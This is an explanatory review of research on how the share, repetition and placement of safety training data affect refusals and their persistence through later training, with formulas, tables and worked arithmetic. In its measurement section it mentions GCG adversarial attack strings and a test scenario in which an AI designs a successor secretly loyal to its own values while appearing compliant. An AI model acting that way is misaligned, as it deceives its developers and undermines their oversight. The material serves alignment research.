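# How the amount, repetition and order of safety training data affect language model behavior

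## Training stages, the three choices about data, and how robustness is measured

Safety training data is text that developers use to make a language model refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and behave acceptably as an AI assistant. It includes sample refusals, essays about how AI systems ought to act, and stories in which an AI passes up a chance to gain power. Developers have to decide how much of this text to include, how many times to train on it, and where in the training run to put it.

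These decisions matter more because models often lose good behavior after learning it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Mid-Training* that a model may quickly lose safety when later training contains little or no safety data, even if the later data is meant only to improve general ability. A model may therefore behave differently right after training on safety text than it does after more training.

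### Learning from text, one step at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this as a series of classification problems, each with a little more context than the one before. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

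L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so unexpected text adds more than familiar text.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) writes the basic rule as:

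θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over a whole web-scale dataset would take far too long, so each step uses a batch, a small sample of the data. A passage directly affects the parameters only at the steps whose batches contain it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training run at the Allen Institute for AI, including the data. The institute pretrained its 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took nearly 1.5 million steps. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then decayed to a tenth of that. The same gradient therefore moves the parameters ten times as far at the peak as at the end, which complicates any decision about where to put safety text. Little training follows late text to overwrite its effects, but each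 step on that text changes the parameters less.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It trains the model to predict the next token in general text such as web pages, academic papers and code. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more selected body of text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Midtraining in Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and was followed by training on long documents. The final window is the last block of text before fine-tuning.

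Post-training is everything after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict tokens in example conversations. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3's version samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group average.

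Models normally learn to refuse during post-training. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 has 2.27 million examples, and 89,642 of them (about 4%) are categorized as safety. The preference data has 200,000 prompts, including 11,881 safety prompts (about 6%). The RL data covers math, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. None of these stages has a category for honesty. The closest is a set of 290 prompts about the model's identity. Any other honesty training is mixed into the general categories, where it is hard to count.

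Text about AI conduct is a different case because web data already contains a lot of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a blocklist to catch discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human intelligences, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. The blocklist probably also caught passing mentions, so the share containing serious discussion is likely lower. Tice and colleagues also added synthetic documents (articles, stories and reports written by language models), which made up about 1% of all tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead intervene at midtraining, with about 200 million tokens that mix safety problems and general ones.

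### Share, repetition and placement

Share is the fraction of all training tokens that come from a given kind of text. Repetition is training on the same text more than once, and one full pass over a dataset is an epoch. Placement is when in training the text appears. Dose is how much of a given kind of text a model trains on, measured as a number of documents or tokens or as a share.

In a training run of 100 billion tokens, a collection of 100 million tokens of safety text would make up 0.1% of the data if the model trained on it once. If the model trained on it four times and the run stayed the same length, safety text would make up 400 million tokens, or 0.4%, with no new text added. Reaching 0.4% without repetition would require another 300 million tokens of new safety text.

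Either version can go anywhere in the run. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run lasts 25,000 steps. Spreading the single pass evenly puts about 4,000 tokens of safety text in every batch, while placing it in one block fills 25 consecutive batches. A block at the very start falls in the warm-up, when the learning rate is close to zero, and nearly 25,000 steps of other text follow it. A block at the end is the last text the model trains on before fine-tuning.

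Repetition here means only the repetition of identical text. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents to match 2,671 of their test questions, with an average of 2,815 documents per question showing an AI choosing the aligned action. These documents present the same lesson thousands of times in different words. An experiment on second and third epochs, which repeat identical text, does not establish the effect of such rewording.

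The effect of timing is hard to isolate because starting safety training earlier usually also means the model sees more safety data. If a developer mixes safety text into the 100-billion-token run at a steady 0.1%, the model sees 100 million tokens of it when the mixing starts at the beginning and 40 million when it starts at the 60% mark. If the model with the earlier start behaves better, the cause could be the timing or the extra 60 million tokens. Raising the rate to 0.25% for the later start brings its total up to 100 million, but it also makes the safety text more concentrated.

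In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Models that started earlier therefore also trained on more of the mixture containing safety data, with 600 billion tokens for the earliest start and 240 billion for the latest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that more is always better. However, an intermediate amount could be best, in which case the amount of safety data could still explain the pattern.

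One comparison by Tice and colleagues also changes timing and dose together. The models with synthetic documents throughout training were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the models that had them only in midtraining were trained on about 500 million. A second comparison mostly avoids this problem by using a variant that got its 500 million tokens in an extra 1-billion-token phase after midtraining, which matches the midtraining-only dose. The concentration still differs a great deal, since synthetic text made up about 1% of midtraining and half of the extra phase.

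The cleanest design changes only the order of the data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took two copies of a partly trained model and trained both on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Because the content and totals match, any difference between the copies is probably due to the order. The safety collection held only 219 million unique tokens, so reaching 500 million took about 2.3 passes. To check the effect of this repetition, Lu and colleagues trained another version on a single pass, but this also cut the amount of safety text by more than half.

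### What the experiments count

The refusal rate is the fraction of test prompts that a model refuses, usually prompts that ask for something harmful. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained any of ten phrases, such as "I cannot." This method is crude because a model can apologize and then comply, so they compared its results with those of a trained classifier that classifies replies by their meaning. The two methods agreed on 97–99% of the replies.

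A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but would be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Sam and colleagues send the model ordinary requests and use a language model as judge to sort each reply into one of four classes: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. They count partial and full refusals as over-refusal. Unhelpful compliance does not count, so a model with a low over-refusal rate may still be unhelpful.

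The attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts on which a model complies with a harmful request. Researchers who study data poisoning also use the term for the fraction on which a planted behavior appears. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a garbled reply neither refuses nor helps an attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates when they should not, and that a comparison makes sense only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. For example, if an attack works one time in ten and attempts are independent, a test that allows one attempt gives a rate of 10%, while a test that allows ten and counts any success gives 65% for the same model. Differences within one experiment, where the prompts, the sampling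 and the judge stay fixed, are much more trustworthy than differences between percentages from separate papers.

Tice and colleagues test how a model chooses when its own interests seem to be at stake, which the measures above reveal little about. Their misalignment rate is the fraction of test scenarios in which a model picks the action labeled misaligned. They wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of a language model, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the specification. They ask each question in eight formats that vary the wording and the order of the answers. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. The model only selects an action, and Tice and colleagues say the test measures propensity rather than the ability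 to carry out the action.

### What remains after more training

All four measures can describe a model at one moment. Retention needs two measurements, before and after a later stage of training. For refusals, the difference is erosion, in percentage points:

E = R(before the later stage) − R(after it)

Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests after SFT, and both then go through the same preference optimization. Model A's refusal rate falls to 60% and model B's to 80%, so A has lost 30 points and B has lost 10. Testing them only after SFT would have missed this difference, and Lu and colleagues found real pairs of models that behave this way. This loss, called erosion, can mislead when the starting rates differ. A third model that fell from 50% to 45% would have the lowest erosion of the three but also the lowest refusal rate, so a report of erosion should include the starting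 and final rates.

Safety can also increase in a later stage. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 had an overall safety score of 65.3 after preference optimization, 68.8 after RL and 83.6 after a much longer RL run, even though the RL data had no safety category. The score doesn't measure refusals alone, but the increase is a reason to measure the effect of later training rather than assume that it reduces safety.

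Researchers test robustness under three kinds of pressure, including adversarial prompts and benign fine-tuning. Adversarial prompts change the model's input but not its parameters. Sam and colleagues, for example, use GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text to append to a harmful request and tunes it against each model. Benign fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on harmless data, with no intent to affect safety. The same study used one epoch of grade-school math problems.

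Further post-training is the next stage of training that the developer runs. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs and, separately, RL on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If this stage includes new safety examples, it can teach the model to refuse again and hide what the model had lost, so Zhao and colleagues also ran SFT and RL on general data alone. A model that stays safe after this training has still not been tested against an optimized attack string, and results from one kind of test should not be used in place of the others.

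## What repeated passes over the same text teach a model

A developer with less safety text than they want can train on the same text again, as Lu and colleagues did. Whether extra passes help depends on how many there are, how much other text is mixed in, and what the model is supposed to learn. Most of the evidence comes from training on web text, mathematics and invented biographies rather than on refusals.

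### From lower loss to word-for-word recall

Every time a passage appears in a batch, the gradient step makes its tokens more probable. Some of what the model learns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a letter, carries over to other text, while the rest applies only to that passage. The model tends to run out of general things to learn first, so on later passes it improves mostly by fitting the exact sequence of words. Loss on the training text then keeps falling while loss on unseen text of the same kind levels off or rises, which researchers call overfitting.

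A model can have a low loss on a text and still fail to reproduce it verbatim. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so to reproduce 50 tokens it must rank the correct one first 50 times in a row. If each correct token had an independent 90% chance of ranking first, the model would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time, compared with 61% of the time if the chance were 99%. Real tokens aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a gradual fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in recall.

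Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's recall of a text grows with the number of copies in its training data. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters, and searched their 825-gigabyte training set for repeated sequences. They grouped these by length and by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, with 1,000 sequences in each group. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and counted a success only if it produced those 50 exactly.

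The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies added about the same amount. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of the sequences that appeared 100 times. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a model can have memorized a text that it fails to reproduce from a short prompt.

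Text that people copy many times is unusual, which weakens comparisons with text that has fewer copies. In a separate test of T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recall than those with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the sequences in the lower range were mostly blank space. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by assigning copy counts at random. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data between 0 and 256 times, then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies produced stronger memorization in the smaller training set, so describing the dose requires both the number of copies and the total amount of training text.

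### When a small repeated set harms the whole model

Repeating part of the training data can also impair what a model learns from the rest. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from repeating a small subset. The researchers varied the subset's size, and so the number of repeats. When the subset was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted unseen text about as well as a model half its size.

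Repetition did the most damage at intermediate levels, at about the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero. A large subset repeated a few times did little damage, and so did a tiny subset repeated many thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a subset between these extremes is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

Repeated data harmed some abilities, including copying, far more than it harmed overall loss. The researchers tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. When repeated text made up 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, a model's overall loss matched that of a model about 1.15 times smaller, while its copying matched that of a model up to three times smaller. Repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of a model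 that continue a pattern from earlier in the input. Later fine-tuning made the model forget the repeated text, but it still performed worse than a model pretrained on unique text.

If a developer repeated a 100-million-token safety collection 100 times in a 100-billion-token run, it would match the harmful case exactly, making up 10% of the training tokens. Four passes would fall far short of that, at 0.4%. The repeated text's share of the training data matters as well as the number of repetitions. Wei and colleagues repeated some texts 256 times and found no loss of general ability, but all their insertions together made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

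### What a repeated token is worth

For moderate repetition there is a formula. It starts from a standard scaling law, which predicts a model's loss on unseen text from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit the other constants to training runs. The law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

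D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats, which is the number of epochs minus one. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the fit put it at about 15. For 100 million unique tokens, the formula gives:

- **4 epochs (R = 3):** 100 million + 1,500 million × (1 − exp(−0.2)) ≈ 372 million effective tokens, or 93% of the 400 million that the model processes.
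- **40 epochs (R = 39):** 100 million + 1,500 million × (1 − exp(−2.6)) ≈ 1.49 billion effective tokens, or 37% of the 4 billion that it processes.

The first repeat is worth about 97% as much as new text, and the 39th is worth about 8% as much. Effective data cannot exceed 1.6 billion tokens, no matter how many epochs follow.

This is well supported for small numbers of epochs. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. The figure for 40 epochs is much less reliable. Under the formula, extra repeats can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss rose partway through training.

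Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, handle that case by counting repeated tokens at full value and then adding a penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is:

P·R·(N/U)

P is a fitted constant. For the same text and number of repeats, the penalty is ten times as large for a model with ten times the parameters. Fits with more free constants suggest that the real penalty grows faster than this with both repeats and model size. The researchers trained hundreds of models, but only up to 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs.

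They also used each formula to choose a model for a fixed budget, then trained both models. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 500 million parameters and 7 epochs, while the penalty formula gave 700 million parameters and 5 epochs. The model trained for 5 epochs predicted unseen text better. The harm from repetition also depends on settings unrelated to the data. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, cut P by about 70%.

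In these experiments the whole dataset repeats, whereas safety text is usually a small part of a mixture. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, studied such mixtures using chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. They had 300 million tokens of each and mixed one kind at a time into 200 billion tokens of pretraining. At a 5% share, the model passed over the specialized text about 33 times, yet after fine-tuning it reached a lower test loss than a model that hadn't seen that text in pretraining. During fine-tuning, when models trained on the specialized text alone, test loss began to rise after about 5 epochs. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to the general text in every pretraining batch, which keeps the model from overfitting the small dataset.

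Dilution did not prevent overfitting when the music notation dataset had only 3 million tokens, since even a 0.1% share of the full run meant about 67 passes over it. A few thousand refusals of several hundred tokens each would be close to that size, while a large synthetic safety corpus would be closer to the 300-million-token case.

### Spacing the repeats

Two developers can repeat a text equally often and leave very different gaps between the repeats. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose choosing the gap by how quickly the model forgets. They compare the loss on a passage when the model first meets it with the loss after τ more tokens of other text:

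Δ(τ) = loss at first exposure − loss after τ more tokens

A large Δ means the model still retains something about the passage. The retention window is the longest τ for which Δ stays above a chosen threshold. In its full definition, the memorization window is the smaller of the retention window and the length of training at which test performance peaks. This comparison is a little awkward because the first is a gap between exposures and the second is a total amount of training, but the retention window was much smaller in the experiments.

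Suppose a model trains on N tokens in a fixed order and then starts again, so that it sees each passage once every N tokens. If N is shorter than the memorization window, the passage returns while the model still retains it, so the repeat teaches little and adds to the risk of overfitting. If N is about equal to the window, the passage returns just as the model begins to forget it, which Zuo and colleagues propose as the best use of a repeat. If N is longer, the model has partly forgotten the passage and must relearn it. This avoids overfitting, but Zuo and colleagues leave open whether it lowers final performance.

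The estimated retention window was 1 to 5 billion tokens for a model with 100 million parameters. A second experiment used a fixed 800 million tokens of math text and varied the gap between repeats by adding different amounts of web text. Accuracy on math problems peaked after about 30 epochs with a gap of 850 million tokens, about 125 epochs with 950 million, and about 175 epochs with 1.6 billion. A gap of 3.2 billion tokens gave much the same result as 1.6 billion.

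Spacing can't fully explain the results, because adding just 50 million tokens of web text barely changed the spacing but greatly improved results over math text alone. The variety of the added text must matter too. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their design changes the mixture along with the spacing, and that they tested one model size and one subject. They also measured retention at a constant learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found that retention depends on the learning-rate schedule and on when a text appears in the run, so a single retention window may not apply to a whole run.

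If the estimate applied to safety text, a model would forget an example between exposures in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. Four passes over a 100-million-token collection, spread evenly through a 100-billion-token pretraining run, would leave 25 billion tokens between exposures. In a fine-tuning stage on that collection alone, the gap would be only 100 million tokens, so the model would see each refusal again long before forgetting it.

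### When repetition beats more data

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found large gains from many epochs of fine-tuning, even though the reasoning above implies that these should be wasteful or harmful. They fine-tuned base models on worked solutions and other long reasoning examples, keeping the number of training updates at 51,200 and varying only the balance between epochs and distinct examples. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

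| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3 7B: training tokens predicted correctly | Olmo 3 7B: test accuracy | Qwen3-4B: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo 3 for 128 epochs on 400 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of a single pass over 51,200 examples. The gains stopped at about the point where the model could predict every training token. With further repetition, Olmo 3's accuracy held steady, but the smaller Qwen model's fell to less than half of its peak, so the safe number of epochs differs between models.

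Two further results suggest that repetition taught the models to carry long reasoning through to an answer, more than it taught them any particular mathematics. After one epoch, Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. They chose the learning rate using the single-epoch setup, which should, if anything, have favored that setup.

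Loss on unseen examples kept rising while test accuracy improved, so a model can get worse at predicting text while getting better at the task its developers care about. The repeated-data formulas estimate how well a model predicts text, which is a good reason not to treat them as predictions about behavior. For example, even if a formula puts four epochs at 93% of the value of new text, they may not have 93% of the effect on refusals.

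### Reciting a text without being able to use it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a case in which more repetition had almost no effect. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions and answers were not.

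With one fixed biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over each biography. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

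Rewording and reordering each contributed. Five versions with different wording but the same sentence order gave 41%, and five that only shuffled the same six sentences gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model was trained on a single version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to recall the employer from the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that contains only the name. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, a classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

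The model also gained usable knowledge when training included question-and-answer examples for half of the people from the start. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Repetition therefore failed when the model saw facts in a single form and learned only afterward what questions about them look like.

### One refusal many times, or many refusals once

Training a model on one refusal a thousand times may use as many safety tokens as training it on refusals of a thousand different requests, but the model may learn something different. The biography experiments suggest that the repeated refusal could become tied to the wording of one request, so the model might reliably refuse that request but comply with a paraphrase. The thousand different requests share less wording, so what they have in common is closer to the harm that the developer wants the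 model to respond to.

The analogy is imperfect because a birth date is arbitrary, and nothing else in the training data would help a model work it out. A pretrained model has already seen many descriptions of crimes and dangers, so fine-tuning may only need to connect that knowledge to a way of responding. Refusing would then be more like finishing an answer, which Kopiczko and colleagues' models learned well from 400 examples. But those 400 examples were all different, so the result doesn't support repeating a single one. More plausibly, safety data may be usable for many passes if it is varied, but extra passes over a narrow set are a poor substitute for variety.

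None of the experiments on repetition described here measured refusals or honesty, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues isolated the effect of repeating safety text. A direct test would train two models on the same number of safety tokens, for example four passes over 100 million for one and a single pass over 400 million for the other, and compare their refusals of unfamiliar requests both right after that training and after a later training stage. Training a third model on a few refusals repeated thousands of times would show whether variety matters as much for refusals as it does for biographies.

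## Why recent data counts more, and why earlier data still pulls back

Even if a model trains on a safety text many times, how much it retains depends on the training that follows. Text from late in a training run usually affects the finished model more than text from early on. But a falling learning rate can reverse this, and models that lose a fine-tuned behavior often revert toward what they learned in pretraining.

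### How later training overwrites earlier training

A model stores everything it learns in the same parameters. Suppose one batch contains a sample refusal, and the gradient step makes its words more probable. The next batch contains recipes and computer code, and its step changes many of the same parameters to improve predictions of that text. Nothing in the second batch keeps the refusal probable, so some of the first step's effect disappears. After thousands of such steps, the model may predict the refusal hardly better than text it has never seen. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting."

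The small model that Zuo and colleagues tested had an advantage on text it had already seen, but lost most of it within 1 to 5 billion tokens. The advantage was largest for passages seen about 150 million tokens earlier. It faded in the same way after 20 billion tokens of training as after 500 billion, so further training did not make this model better at retaining text.

Weight decay causes a second, more predictable kind of forgetting. Most developers train language models with an optimizer called AdamW, whose basic step is:

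θ(new) = (1 − ηλ) θ(old) − η u

Here u is the gradient after AdamW has smoothed and rescaled it, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The old parameters are the sum of all earlier updates, so every step multiplies each of those updates by (1 − ηλ). After n steps at a constant learning rate, the fraction of an update left is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, or about exp(−ηλn).

With η = 0.0003, the peak learning rate in Olmo 3, and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what remains of each earlier update. With batches of 4 million tokens, about 74% of an update's direct contribution remains after 10,000 steps (40 billion tokens of later text) and about 5% after 100,000 steps (400 billion tokens).

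This arithmetic leaves out how updates affect one another. An early update changes the starting point for every later gradient, so it can shape the model long after its direct contribution is gone. Later batches can also restore what weight decay removes, as they do for grammar and common facts. But gradients from unrelated text can cancel an update much sooner than weight decay shrinks it. In this example, five billion tokens is only 1,250 steps, and weight decay would remove less than 4% of an update over that span. Yet the model that Zuo and colleagues trained had lost most of its advantage on text it had seen five billion tokens earlier. Their model was very small, so the comparison is rough.

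Weight decay matters even less in fine-tuning, where learning rates are usually much lower. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it would remove about 1% of the earlier updates over 10,000 steps. If a model loses many of its refusals during post-training, the new gradients are almost certainly the cause.

### Why the very last text need not count most

Real training runs change the learning rate as they go. The direct contribution of the update at step i to the final parameters, after T steps, is then proportional to:

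ηᵢ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor is the update's initial size, and the rest is how much it shrinks afterward. Late updates shrink less but start out smaller. The table shows the result for a run of 1 million steps in which the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero, with λ = 0.1 and no warm-up.

| Point in the run | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Fraction of the update left at the end | Final contribution, relative to a fresh update at the peak rate |
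|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | under 0.001% | almost zero |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 82% | 18% | 62% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% | over 99% | 1.0% |

An update contributes most when it comes about 82% of the way through the run. An update at the 99% mark contributes slightly less than one from the middle.

Bergsma and colleagues looked for this effect in real models with what they call a training re-evaluation curve. They finish training, freeze the parameters, and run the original training batches through the finished model in their original order:

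L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T is the final set of parameters. All the batches come from the same mixture of text, so differences in average loss should reflect when the model saw a batch, not how hard the batch is. The curve dips at the text that the finished model fits best, whereas it would be flat if the model retained everything equally well.

The position of the dip depends on the learning-rate schedule. When Bergsma and colleagues cut the rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the lowest point came before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterward. When the rate declined steadily to zero, the lowest point came slightly before the end. Several of the same researchers reported in *Straight to Zero* (2025) that models trained with a constant rate, or with a decline to only a tenth of the peak, strongly overfit the end of their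 data. The rule that the latest data counts most therefore holds only for some schedules.

To test whether the dip is a good place for valuable data, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy mixture. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Under all three, the model that got this text at the lowest point of the curve best predicted new text of the same kind. They then continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model, adding a block of math-heavy text either halfway through the extra training or at its end. Adding it halfway gave better results at all three learning rates they tried, although at the highest rate even the resulting model did worse than the one they had started from.

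A developer can't train a large model twice to find the dip, so the researchers predict its position with:

predicted curve = 1 − c^0.5 × f^m

In this formula, c is the rescaled contribution from the earlier expression, f is the fraction of training completed, and m is an exponent fitted to small models. The f^m term reduces the predicted influence of early text beyond what weight decay does, because old updates become less useful as the parameters keep changing. Predictions using constants fitted at 111 million parameters correlated at about 0.98 with the real curves of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters.

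Training on grade-school math problems at the end of pretraining greatly improved the score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a test of such problems, but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter model's score. The formula may explain this difference. The larger model's final phase lasted 40 million tokens, with batches of 16 million, so the model was updated only about three times while the learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain the model to test this explanation.

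A small block of refusals in the last few steps before fine-tuning could have just as little effect. But the re-evaluation curves measure how well a model predicts code, math and web text, and refusals may not follow the same pattern. Sam and colleagues and Lu and colleagues therefore changed where safety text appears in training. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the curve is a good guide only within one training setup, because two setups can reach similarly low re-evaluation losses and still differ in how well their models handle new text.

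### Saving the best data for a low learning rate

Many developers put their best data last, but the learning rate is usually lowest then, so that data changes the model less. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a much lower loss on high-quality text than random order did. This advantage shrank as the decay became longer or deeper, and nearly vanished under standard schedules.

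Each batch is a noisy sample of the data. Lowering the learning rate helps average out that noise, but it also shrinks the useful part of each step. Luo and colleagues avoided this by keeping the rate constant and averaging the parameters of the last six checkpoints. With this method, sorted data scored 50.95 on average across eight benchmarks. With a standard schedule, sorted data scored 50.34 and randomly ordered data scored 50.56. These differences are small. Sorting also became worthwhile when the rate fell only to about a third of its peak.

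*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the better order for training data reversed when the learning rate schedule changed. In more than 250 runs, the researchers continued training pretrained models on web text and a fixed amount of math. When the learning rate fell during this training, starting the math earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on math than saving it for a pure block at the end. When the rate stayed constant, the pure block at the end gave the lower loss.

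The best results came from keeping the rate high after the math began and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, this beat both a constant rate and a decline that began when the math did. For the main 630-million-parameter model, the best decline took up the last 40% of the math period when the share of math was constant, and the last 20% when the share rose gradually.

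A smaller experiment in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) fits this pattern. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly hurt under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually through most of the run.

Pretraining to the lowest possible loss may not be best if fine-tuning comes next. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained without learning-rate decay. An experiment on the timing of safety text therefore needs to report the learning-rate schedule, since the same order of data can look better or worse under a different schedule.

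### The even spread of memorized text in Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) found that the order of training data had almost no effect on which sequences a model memorized. The researchers released a family of models together with the exact order of their training data. To test memorization, they gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events occur at random at a constant average rate. If late text were easier to recall, memorized sequences would have clustered toward the end of the run. The researchers concluded that a developer can't keep a model from memorizing a text by moving it to the beginning or the end.

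In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied the same family of models and came to the opposite conclusion. They measured how the probability a model gives to a whole sequence changed, comparing text it had trained on with text it had not over the same period. By the end of the first pass over the data, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer statistically detectable, and the last batches had the strongest effect. They advise putting text early if a model should learn from it without memorizing it. They suspect that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods.

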